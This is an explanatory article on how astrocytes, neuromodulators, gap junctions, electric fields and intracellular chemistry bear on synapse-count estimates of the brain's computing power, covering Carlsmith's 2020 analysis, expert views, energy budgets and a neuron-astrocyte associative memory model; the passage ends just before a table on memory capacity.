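# Glia, neuromodulators and molecular signals in estimates of the brain's computing power

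## What a synapse count measures and what it leaves out

An estimate of the brain's computing power is the estimated number of calculations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Most estimates multiply the number of synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, by how often signals cross them. This method leaves out a lot of other activity in the brain. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes raise and lower the calcium inside them, chemicals such as dopamine spread across whole regions, some nerve cells share electric current directly, and chains of chemical reactions run inside every cell. Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as computing and, if it does, how much it would add to the total.

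### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive most of its input, and a long axon that carries its output. At rest, the voltage across its outer membrane is typically about −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise this voltage to a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse runs down the axon. Neuroscientists call this pulse an action potential or, more often, a spike.

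Most synapses are chemical synapses, where a gap about 20 nanometres wide separates the two cells and the spike itself does not cross. Instead, the spike lets calcium into the tip of the axon. The calcium can cause small sacs there to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on the far side. The receptors open channels, directly or indirectly, and the receiving neuron's voltage moves a little up or down. The synaptic weight is how strongly a spike at that synapse can be expected to push the receiving cell towards or away from firing. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists treat them as the main thing the brain adjusts when it learns.

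FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure a computer's processing speed. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A V100, a chip that sold for around $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10^14 of these per second. Memory and the speed of moving data can matter just as much, so an estimate in FLOP/s cannot show that a particular machine would be sufficient.

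### The standard estimate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, worked through the synapse count in unusual detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI systems could do what people do. The core of it is one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

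Carlsmith uses a figure of 10^14 to 10^15 for the number of synapses in the brain. Figures like this are extrapolations. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, the research group AI Impacts scales up from about 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The neocortex accounts for around 80% of the brain's volume but only around 44% of its energy use. Scaling by volume multiplies the neocortical count by about 1.3, and scaling by energy use multiplies it by about 2.3, which gives an estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain.

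The firing rate is more contentious. Some neurons can fire over 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed averages near that rate. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mostly because spikes use so much energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may also over-represent the most active cells, which would inflate the measured averages. If the true figure were nearer 10, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

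In the simplest estimate, simulating one spike at one synapse takes one operation, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real synapse, the effect changes over time as channels open and then close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that. Carlsmith goes up to 100, which covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves room for other complications.

The low values multiply to 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high values to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. Middle values (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second, 10 operations) give about 10^15, which is roughly Carlsmith's best guess. Other estimates fall low in this range. In Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, multiplies 10^10 neurons in the cortex by 1,000 connections each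 and one spike per second to get 10^13. A later blog post, *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi*, calls Carlsmith's count of synaptic spikes too cautious and narrows it from 10^13–10^15 per second to 10^13–10^14.

The result of this arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one operation per update, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of the range even without including astrocytes.

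The range also has to cover what the receiving neuron does with its inputs, which neuroscientists call the firing decision. Here Carlsmith counts neurons instead of synapses. At the low end, each of 10^11 neurons needs one trivial operation every 10 milliseconds. At the high end, each neuron needs about a million FLOP/s, because the computer solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, 10,000 times a second. The totals are again 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

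Carlsmith makes a similar allowance for learning, of up to 100 operations per spike. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on whether the neurons on both sides have been active takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The larger figure leaves room for some models of a complex synapse, which has several internal variables that change at different speeds instead of a single weight.

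These budgets agree, but they are not three independent measurements. Carlsmith says the low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent. The starting point was one operation per spike, and a hundredfold margin above that happened to cover many models of firing and learning. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is therefore a plausible ballpark. It estimates what would be enough with the right software, and a more efficient program might need far less. With those cautions, it is the baseline for judging whether any further signal would add enough computation to change the estimate.

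### The signals outside the count

Glia are the brain's cells that are not neurons, and the case for a role in computing is strongest for one type, astrocytes. Astrocytes clear away neurotransmitter, buffer ions and supply neurons with fuel. *Advances in astrocytic calcium signaling research* (2025) explains that their activity takes the form of calcium signals, which are temporary changes in the calcium inside the cell. They do not fire spikes. A single astrocyte may envelop hundreds of thousands of synapses, according to *High-Frequency Imaging Reveals Synchronised Delta- and Theta-Band Ca2+ Oscillations* (2024). Many researchers now speak of a tripartite synapse, which consists of the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the astrocyte branch beside them. In this view, astrocytes also release substances that act on neurons, a process called gliotransmission.

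Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as noradrenaline and dopamine, that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift hundreds of micrometres before they act. Nearly all neuropeptides act slowly because they work through metabotropic receptors, which set off chemical reactions inside the receiving cell instead of opening a channel directly.

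An electrical synapse joins two cells through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass straight from one cell into the other. Current can flow both ways, and voltage changes too small to set off a spike still get through. These connections are a minority in the brain. (Astrocytes have gap junctions too, and form networks through them.)

Active neurons also produce weak electric fields, which can slightly change the voltage of neighbouring neurons without a synapse. This is called ephaptic coupling. In experiments the change has been under half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold.

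Chemical reactions inside cells build and remove receptors and switch genes on and off, which changes how strongly a synapse responds. The baseline range already includes learning rules that summarise these effects in a few operations, but it does not account for the possibility that the molecules also store or process information that no synaptic weight reflects.

Carlsmith also considers blood flow and variations in spike shape, but most of the debate has been about the five candidates above. They differ greatly in speed and reach. Most of the typical values below come from studies Carlsmith surveyed in 2020, while the longer astrocyte times come from work published in 2024.

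| Signal | Typical speed | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapse (for comparison) | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | One receiving cell |
| Astrocyte calcium signals | About 0.1 second for the fastest local responses; often seconds; minutes across a network | From the surroundings of one synapse to many connected astrocytes |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes | Groups of cells; hundreds of micrometres for some neuropeptides |
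| Electrical synapses | A fraction of a millisecond | The two cells they join, though linked cells may synchronise as a group |
| Electric fields | Uncertain; slow waves that fields may carry travel at about 0.1 metres per second | Nearby groups of cells |
| Reactions inside cells | Seconds for many reactions at synapses; minutes or more for gene activity | One synapse, or the whole cell |

The astrocyte row has the widest range, so it matters a lot which end one uses. The fastest reported responses that Carlsmith found came about 120 milliseconds after neurons became active. *A spatial threshold for astrocyte calcium surge* (2024) instead timed the calcium rise from the start of a sensory stimulus, and found that it took 11.1 seconds to appear in the astrocytes' branches and 13.2 seconds in their cell bodies. Those are averages from only three animals, but the gap between 0.12 and 11 seconds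 is far too large for sampling error to explain. Different signals in astrocytes seem to operate on quite different timescales.

The reach of astrocyte signals also varies. The review *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (2025) describes tiny zones in the finest astrocyte branches where a calcium signal usually stays confined, so that an astrocyte might act on individual synapses. *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes* (2024) reports that brief doses of two common neurotransmitters, glutamate and GABA, delivered to a small part of one astrocyte to imitate neurons, set off a calcium response that spread well beyond that cell and unfolded over minutes. Descriptions of astrocytes as slow and diffuse, or as fast and precise, each fit only some of their signals.

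### What matters and what it costs

Two questions about a signal are easily confused: how much the brain's performance would suffer without it, and how many FLOP/s it would take to reproduce what it contributes.

How much something matters to an outcome can differ greatly from how much computation it takes to simulate. A kettle won't boil water for tea unless its switch is on, and a simulation can represent the switch with a single bit. Reproducing every eddy in the boiling water would keep a large computer busy for a long time, but it wouldn't change how the tea tastes.

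Signals in the brain could fall anywhere between these cases. In the Open Philanthropy notes, Zador places neuromodulation close to the switch, as something that may be vital but require little computation. A signal could also be vital and require a lot of computation, for instance if each astrocyte combined the activity of thousands of synapses in a way that no simple formula captured. An experiment that silences astrocytes and finds a change in behaviour is good evidence that they matter, but very little evidence of how much computation they require.

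The baseline range is also so wide that a signal can require a lot of computing and still make little difference. If astrocytes needed as much computing as all the neurons and synapses combined, the estimate would double, but the ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000. To raise the estimate tenfold, the signals outside the count would have to need nine times as much computing as everything inside it. Modeling the brain in finer detail can easily add that much. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation gave estimates from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules.

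Nobody yet knows which details are needed. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the functional importance of gap junctions, specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators as poorly understood, and note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation. But an emulation, as they define it, must reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while Carlsmith requires only a system that performs the same tasks. Such a system could therefore leave out a signal that an emulation needs.

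Carlsmith thinks the other signals may well matter, but would probably add little to an estimate of the brain's computing power that already covers spikes, synapses and learning. Some researchers who study astrocytes hold that these cells take part in the computation itself, gathering information from many synapses and changing what neurons do next. Other researchers argue that neuromodulators determine what a circuit does, so the same wiring behaves differently in different chemical conditions. Some hold that molecules inside cells do much of the brain's computing, in which case a synapse count misses most of it.

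## The case that the other signals add little

Carlsmith accepts that neuromodulators matter greatly to brain function, and he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that glia help process information. He still expects both to add little to the baseline estimate. He bases this on the properties of the signals themselves, neuroscientists' opinions, how the brain spends its energy, and artificial networks that work without these signals.

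### Carlsmith's four tests

For each signal, Carlsmith asks how fast it is, how precisely it is aimed, how common it is, and how good the evidence is that the brain's performance depends on it. Speed matters because slow parts change state only a few times a second, which normally limits how much useful calculation they can do. Precision matters because a chemical that spreads over a thousand cells delivers the same message to all of them, while a thousand synapses could each deliver a different one. Frequency matters because a rare signal needs to be simulated only rarely. He asks about evidence because researchers have seen many of these effects only in slices of tissue in a dish, and he doesn't assume that they also occur, and matter, in a living animal.

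His scores, in condensed form, are as follows.

| Signal | Speed | Precision | Number or frequency | Evidence that performance depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators, neuropeptides and similar chemicals | Slow | Mostly poor | Very common, though cells release some of them rarely | Strong |
| Glia | About 0.1 second at best, often seconds or more | Can respond to a single synapse | About as many as neurons; 20–40% are astrocytes | Moderate |
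| Electrical synapses | Very fast | Good | Probably rarer than chemical synapses | Some, but experts give them a smaller role |
| Electric fields | Uncertain | Poor | Unknown | Weak |
| Variations in spike shape and other axon effects | From about 15 milliseconds to minutes | Good | Unclear | Mostly from tissue in a dish |
| Blood flow | Hundreds of milliseconds | Poor | Unknown | Weak |

No signal does well on all four. The evidence is strongest for the chemicals, but they are slow and spread widely. Some are also released surprisingly rarely. Carlsmith cites a review by Leng and Ludwig, who estimate that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, and that a cell releases one packet of the hormone oxytocin every few seconds. Neurons don't recycle neuropeptides as they do ordinary neurotransmitters, so each release uses a lot of the cell's resources.

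Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss because they are fast and precise. Their low score depends on there being few of them. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that a model can treat an electrical synapse as a connection that updates at every time step, whereas a chemical synapse updates only when a spike arrives. With one-millisecond steps and one spike per second, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses for the two to need the same amount of computation. Carlsmith doesn't have a count that settles this. He keeps the score low mainly because experts treat electrical synapses as a minor part of the brain's information processing.

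The table leaves out chemical reactions inside cells because Carlsmith counts them under learning. He argues that many of them are too slow to need much computing. For example, biologists call gene activation "rapid" when it takes minutes. But he admits that the tests are rules of thumb, and that a slow process could still need a lot of computing if enough variables interact.

### Vital but cheap

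Zador thinks neuromodulation needs little computing because it is the brain's main form of global signaling. He told Open Philanthropy that a global signal takes fewer bits to specify, almost by definition.

Suppose that one dopamine level applies to a million synapses and changes ten times a second. A simulation has to compute ten numbers a second for the dopamine, while the synapses, at 0.1 to 1 spike per second each, need at least 100,000 to a million operations a second. Applying the dopamine level might take one more multiplication per spike, which fits within the allowance of up to 100 operations. Removing the dopamine could still severely disrupt the circuit's behaviour, even though simulating it adds little computation. The simulation would need more computation if each synapse responded to dopamine in its own complicated way, because it would have to compute each of those responses.

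The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter reasons in the same way about electric fields. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, he says the computation needed to model them is "in the noise", since one number would cover thousands of synapses. He expects gap junctions to be easy to model too, because there are few of them, their effect is roughly proportional to the voltage difference, and they add no delay.

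In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) also gave separate ratings for how likely an emulation was to need each feature and how much trouble the feature would be to add. They rated undiscovered neuromodulators "very likely" to be needed but only a "minor" problem, because they would probably work like the known ones. Glia were a "possible" need and also a minor problem. Electric fields were a possible need too, but a "medium" problem, because they would require a fairly fine-grained simulation of the space between cells.

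These ratings were informal and covered everything needed to build an emulation, not just FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if glial processing proved important and fine-grained, an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage, but the computing required would grow much less because calcium signals in glia change slowly. A synapse-counting estimate of FLOP/s could therefore be nearly right even if the same approach greatly underestimated memory.

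### Where the interviewed experts agree

The scientists Carlsmith interviewed disagree about whether glia compute at all. Zador thinks it unlikely, though he considers them very important for understanding disease. He told Open Philanthropy, by analogy, that someone repairing a car needs exactly the right bolt, while someone building a new car from the same template can ignore the thread count.

Adam Marblestone, then a researcher at the AI company Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view from Zador on what glia do. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he considers it clear that glia have a computational role, and points to an experiment in which glia in zebrafish accumulated evidence that then changed the animals' behaviour. But like Zador, he does not expect glia to raise the total much, and he sees no sign that including them would change the estimate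 by orders of magnitude.

Marblestone also doubts that a synapse does a huge amount of computation. According to Open Philanthropy, his best guess is 10 to 100 operations per spike. He would find thousands very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. He is less sure about neuropeptides. They act slowly, but the cortex contains a great many kinds, and he finds it hard to rule out that their interactions require a lot of computation.

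In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says that including glia would double the computing required. He adds that this hardly matters when estimates of the total differ by something like ten orders of magnitude. The notes don't explain the doubling, but Carlsmith gives a simple argument for a similar figure. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if the average glial cell needed no more computing than the average neuron, including all the glia would at most roughly double the total.

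The weak point is the assumption that a glial cell needs as much computation as a neuron. Carlsmith notes that an astrocyte may have more connections to other cells than a neuron has, so a cell-for-cell comparison could underestimate the computation glia need. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* also concludes that glia add little, but bases this on speed. It cites measurements of calcium waves crossing the glia of rat retinas at about 14 to 23 micrometres per second, around a million times slower than a spike. This is good evidence against glia as a fast long-distance network, but it has less bearing on quick calcium signals beside individual synapses.

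Kording thinks glia hardly matter, but this gives little support to the baseline range, because he also thinks neurons themselves may be far more complicated than a synapse count allows. His simple estimate is 10^15 multiplications per second, but if each neuron works like a small three-layer network that trains itself, the figure rises to 10^20, a thousand times the top of the baseline range. He suspects that an accurate model would have to divide each neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces.

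### The energy argument

Processing information uses energy, which is scarce in the brain. If glia did most of the brain's computing on a small share of its energy, it would be odd for the brain to have evolved to use so much energy on neurons. AI Impacts adds that if glia could compute as much as neurons with far less energy, one would expect them to take up most of the brain's volume, which they don't seem to do.

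Carlsmith relies on two sets of figures here. One comes from *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain* (2012), by Zhu, Qiao and colleagues. They used magnetic resonance imaging of phosphorus, which can track ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. They estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, and that neurons account for 96% of energy use in the grey matter of the cortex, where most of the cell bodies and synapses are, and 68% in the white matter, which consists largely of axons.

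In 2001, Attwell and Laughlin estimated the energy used for signaling in the grey matter of rodents. They attributed 47% of it to spikes, 34% to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells, 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage, and only 3% to recycling glutamate, which astrocytes help to do.

This case rests on less independent evidence than the number of citations suggests. For its claim that signaling takes two thirds of the brain's energy, AI Impacts cites a Scientific American article about research co-authored by Wei Chen of the University of Minnesota, who also co-authored the paper by Zhu and colleagues. That paper's 3% figure depends on the assumption that a given type of cell uses about the same energy in grey matter as in white, rather than on direct measurements of single cells.

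Later work gives astrocytes a much larger share of energy use. *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* (2013) describes a series of studies that followed labelled carbon through the living cortex of humans and rodents. These studies consistently found that glia, almost certainly astrocytes, account for 20–25% of oxidative metabolism, the oxygen-using reactions that produce most of the brain's ATP. *Computational Flux Balance Analysis Predicts that Stimulation of Energy Metabolism in Astrocytes* (2016) puts the share in the cortex at up to 30%. Astrocytes fill nearly 20% of cortical tissue, so they would use about as much energy per unit of volume as neurons.

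According to both papers, the older energy budgets greatly underestimated how much energy astrocytes use because they counted little besides glutamate recycling. They left out the energy astrocytes use to take up the potassium that neurons release when they spike.

The correction hasn't become standard. *Dysregulation of Astrocyte Ion Homeostasis and Its Relevance for Stroke-Induced Brain Damage* (2021) still says that astrocytes need only 5–10% of the energy budget of neural activity, and *Metabolic interactions in the brain* (2026) gives them 5–15% of the brain's total. *ATP Metabolism of Astrocytes* (2025) mentions the challenge to the neuron-centred view without settling it. These percentages aren't all shares of the same total, so differing definitions may explain some of the disagreement.

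The 3% figure therefore looks unreliable, but much of the argument doesn't depend on it. If astrocytes used 30% of the energy and computing were proportional to energy, they would add 30/70, or about 43%, to the estimate for everything else, which is still less than Kording's factor of two. The extra energy also largely goes to clearing potassium after neurons fire, and using more energy for that essential work isn't evidence of extra computing.

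The link between energy and computing is the weaker part of the argument. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, say that only about half of the brain's energy use relates directly to processing information. They blocked other processes one at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the fall in oxygen use. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal scaffolding took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making fats took 18%. Making proteins took very little, although cells can't do without it, so a process's energy use is a poor guide to its importance. Carlsmith also points out that a system that uses very little energy can still take a great many operations to simulate in detail.

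Comparisons between species fit the idea that neurons set the brain's energy needs. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. But glucose use per neuron here is the glucose used by all the brain's cells divided by the number of neurons, so it doesn't show how much the neurons used and how much the glia used.

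### The argument from artificial networks

The units in an artificial neural network are very simple. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Engineers can often swap this function for another with little effect. Carlsmith argued in 2020 that such units had proved useful as building blocks, while more biologically detailed models had no comparable practical success.

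That argument is stronger now than in 2020, when he could point to systems that matched people at recognising objects in pictures. As of late 2026, networks built largely from the same simple operations hold long conversations, write working software and prove new mathematical theorems, all without simulating astrocytes, diffusing chemicals or electric fields. The title of a 2025 essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano sums up the point: *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

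So those signals are not necessary for the tasks that such networks perform. This matters a lot for Carlsmith's purpose, which is to match performance by any method. It tells us much less about the brain, which may still rely heavily on those signals to do the same tasks.

The FLOP/s that an artificial network uses to perform a task are enough for that task, but the brain's own method might need more or less. Zador made this point about computer vision to Open Philanthropy in 2019. He compared computer vision to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as an impressive solution to a specific problem that has little bearing on what general intelligence requires. Artificial networks can do far more tasks now, so the comparison is weaker, but they still don't do everything that people do.

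Learning is another gap. Carlsmith notes that training an artificial network seems inefficient in various ways compared with how the brain learns. If neuromodulators or the chemistry inside cells help people learn from fewer examples, we could not tell this from a finished network that works well without them.

Computer chips offer a different reason to think that the synapse count is ample. Someone who didn't know how the V100 chip works might estimate its power by assuming one operation per transistor per clock cycle. With about 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 cycles a second, that gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 the chip actually performs. Carlsmith suspects that counting synapses may overshoot in the same way. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be summarised with about ten variables. If the synapse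 count does overshoot, the baseline may already be high enough to cover other signals. He adds that the analogy can't show how large the overshoot is, and that someone who doesn't understand a system may just as easily leave out something essential.

### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, calls his review of these signals cursory. His conclusion that they add little rests mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat spikes and synapses as the brain's main means of processing information. He acknowledges that this view might come from outdated assumptions or the limits of instruments rather than good evidence. Marblestone similarly told Open Philanthropy that neuroscientists have the concept of a voltage change at a synapse because they can measure one, and that better tools might reveal more complicated logic there.

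The choice of experts may also have biased the result. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 people but didn't try to get a representative sample. He relied on people who were willing to discuss the subject, some of them recommended by others he had interviewed. He thinks this plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Some of the main arguments come from one person, Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose ideas prompted the project. Carlsmith credits Amodei with stressing the difference between how important a signal is and how much computing power it takes to model, and with the argument that glia would less than double the total.

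Several of the experts acknowledged that they had little evidence to go on. Zador told Open Philanthropy that gut feeling and scientific taste were central to his views, and Pearlmutter told it, when asked how much detail a model needs, that "the truth is: we don't know". Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist who is more sceptical of simple models, told Carlsmith that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation. He thinks that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has produced.

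If these experts share a habit of simplifying, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could all be wrong in the same direction. Carlsmith recognises this, and names neuromodulation and glia as prominent candidates for raising the estimate. He says he is least sure of his arguments about gap junctions and unusual signaling in axons. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21, which is 10,000 times the top of his baseline range.

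## The case that astrocytes take part in computation

Many researchers who study astrocytes give them a larger role than Carlsmith does. Murphy-Royal, Ching and Papouin (2023), in *A conceptual framework for astrocyte function*, trace the idea that these cells take part in computation to 1992, when biologists found that calcium inside astrocytes responds to chemicals that act on neurons. A 2026 review, *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease*, calls it a leading theory that astrocytes actively drive information processing, but adds that establishing their causal role will take more work.

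Biological evidence suggests that astrocytes can receive signals from neurons and send signals back. Theorists build on this with mathematical models of what these cells could compute. A working model shows only that astrocytes could compute in a certain way, so the strength of the case depends heavily on which of the model's assumptions researchers have measured.

### How an astrocyte responds to a synapse

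When a spike releases glutamate into a synapse, some of it binds to metabotropic receptors on the adjacent astrocyte branch. Cheli, Angeliu and Paez (2026) describe the chain of reactions that follows in *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*. The receptors switch on an enzyme, phospholipase C, which makes a small messenger molecule called IP3. IP3 opens channels in the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell stores calcium, and calcium flows out into the branch. ATP, acetylcholine and noradrenaline can start the same chain through their own receptors. Calcium can also enter more quickly from outside the cell, through channels that glutamate or ATP opens directly.

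The calcium signal may stay beside that synapse or spread through the cell and into its neighbours. It can then make the astrocyte release substances such as glutamate, ATP or D-serine, a process called gliotransmission. These may change how readily the sending neuron releases its transmitter, or how strongly the receiving neuron responds. This creates a feedback loop in which neurons affect the astrocyte, which in turn affects the synapses between those neurons.

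Researchers understand some links in this chain much better than others. Cheli and colleagues list the step from calcium to release among the main gaps, along with how local and cell-wide signals combine. The chain also changes with age. The glutamate receptor mGluR5 drives calcium signals in young astrocytes, but astrocytes make far less of it after the first three weeks of life, and blocking it in adults does not change the calcium response to stimulation. Adult astrocytes rely more on two other receptors, mGluR2/3, which respond to bursts of activity rather than single stimuli. In one pathway of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, these receptors account for about half of the calcium responses to electrical stimulation. Results from very young animals may therefore be a poor guide to adults, and an adult astrocyte may not register every spike at the synapses it touches.

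### Networks of astrocytes

Each astrocyte has its own territory, which overlaps with neighbouring territories by only about 2 to 5%, according to *Glial Patchwork*. Gap junctions join the cells where they meet. Each gap-junction channel has two halves, one from each cell, and each half is a ring of six proteins called connexins. *Astrocyte–Neuron Networks* lists calcium, IP3, glutamate, ATP and glucose among the substances that pass through, and describes networks of hundreds of cells. The coupling is selective, since not every neighbouring cell belongs to the network.

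Until recently, most researchers traced astrocyte networks by injecting dye into a slice of brain and watching it spread for less than an hour. Slicing cuts many of the connections, and large networks may need longer to fill. Melissa Cooper, Shane Liddelow and colleagues at New York University traced the networks in living mice instead, and published brain-wide maps in Nature in April 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocyte networks span large swaths of brain*, Cooper used a virus to attach an enzyme to the main protein in the astrocytes' gap junctions. For a week the mice drank water containing biotin, a small molecule that the enzyme fastens to whatever passes through the junction. The team then stained the biotin, made the brains transparent and photographed every labelled cell.

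The networks reached much further than most researchers expected. Some stayed in one half of the brain, others crossed into the other half, and some joined regions that neurons do not connect. NYU Langone Health's *Discovery Offers New View of How the Brain Communicates* (2026) also reports that the networks largely disappeared in mice whose astrocytes lacked gap junctions. After the team trimmed the whiskers on one side of the face for several weeks, the network from the brain area that handles whisker touch shrank and connected to different astrocytes. Experience can therefore change the network, which one would expect if it stored information, but also if it delivered supplies and demand fell.

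The maps show where molecules can travel in a week, but not which molecules do so or whether any of them carry a message. At the speed AI Impacts cites for calcium waves in rat retinas, a signal would take 7 to 12 minutes to cross one centimetre, roughly the width of a mouse brain. Aiman Saab, a co-author of the study, suggests in Viciano's *Large networks of support cells in the brain* (2026) that the networks may be a backup system that could spread protective molecules or by-products of metabolism when the local energy supply fails. Two outside scientists told The Transmitter that they wanted more controls. One asked whether the networks look larger if the mice drink biotin for longer, and the other wanted proof that the virus hadn't infected the distant cells directly.

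### Memory inside an astrocyte

The most detailed theory of what astrocytes might compute is in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025), which proposes that memories are stored in the way calcium moves between an astrocyte's branches. *Memory in astrocytes* (Caudle, 2006) had earlier proposed that ion channels in the membranes of astrocytes store information.

The starting point is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory from the early 1980s. Each of its N neurons is on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a memory, the neurons switch one at a time until the original pattern returns. Each state of the network has a number called its energy, which never rises when a neuron switches. The memories are at low points of the energy, and the network settles into one of them.

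In a Hopfield network, the energy is a sum over pairs of neurons. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, explain that this limits the number of memories the network can store because many of them contribute similar amounts to the energy, so the energy valleys around them merge. They instead measure how well the current state overlaps with each memory and raise that overlap to a higher power, which narrows each valley and makes room for more memories. With the fourth power, the energy depends on products of four neurons' states. This is hard to build in a brain because an ordinary synapse joins only two neurons.

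Kozachkov and colleagues show how an astrocyte could supply the missing connections. Their model has these variables:

- xᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and φᵢ is its firing rate.
- sᵢⱼ is the state of the synapse between neurons i and j, and gᵢⱼ is the resulting strength.
- pᵢⱼ is the calcium in the astrocyte branch around that synapse, and ψᵢⱼ is the signal the branch sends.
- Tᵢⱼₖₗ is how strongly the branch at synapse k–l affects the branch at synapse i–j.

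Three equations give the rate at which each variable changes:

τₙ dxᵢ/dt = −λxᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼφⱼ

τₛ dsᵢⱼ/dt = −αsᵢⱼ + φᵢφⱼ + ψᵢⱼ

τₚ dpᵢⱼ/dt = −γpᵢⱼ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗψₖₗ + gᵢⱼ

The τ terms set how slowly neurons, synapses and astrocyte branches respond. The term with a minus sign in each line is a leak, which pulls the variable back towards zero. Apart from this leak, a neuron adds up its inputs, a synapse responds to the two neurons it joins and to its astrocyte branch, and a branch responds to its own synapse and to the other branches.

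The energy of the whole system has six parts. Three belong to the neurons, the synapses and the branches separately, and three to the interactions between neurons and synapses, synapses and branches, and branches and other branches. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, an earlier version of the paper, write the interaction parts out in full:

−½ Σ gᵢⱼφᵢφⱼ − ½ Σ ψᵢⱼgᵢⱼ − ¼ Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗψᵢⱼψₖₗ

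They prove that the total never rises if each unit's output rises or stays the same as its internal state increases. (The exact condition is slightly more general.) The network therefore settles at a local minimum of this total, as a Hopfield network does.

The four-way interaction appears once the synapses and branches stop changing. With their leaks set to zero for simplicity, the synapse equation gives ψᵢⱼ = −φᵢφⱼ, so each branch's signal reflects the joint activity of the two neurons beside it. Putting this into the branch equation gives gᵢⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗφₖφₗ. The strength of the synapse between i and j now depends on what neurons k and l are doing, even if they are at the far end of the astrocyte's territory. The part of the energy that holds the memories becomes

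−¼ Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗφᵢφⱼφₖφₗ

which multiplies four firing rates together. To store a set of memories, the model multiplies the values that neurons i, j, k and l have in each memory, and sets Tᵢⱼₖₗ to the sum of these products. The energy then contains the fourth power of the overlap with each memory, exactly as in Krotov and Hopfield's network.

### How much more it could store

Krotov and Hopfield calculate that the classical Hopfield network can store about N/(2 ln N) random patterns and recall them without errors, while the fourth-power network can store about N³/(30 ln N). The last column below comes from a rule of thumb in Kozachkov and colleagues' paper. Storing K memories of N bits each takes about KN adjustable numbers, so if these are spread over N² branches, each branch needs about K/N links to other branches.

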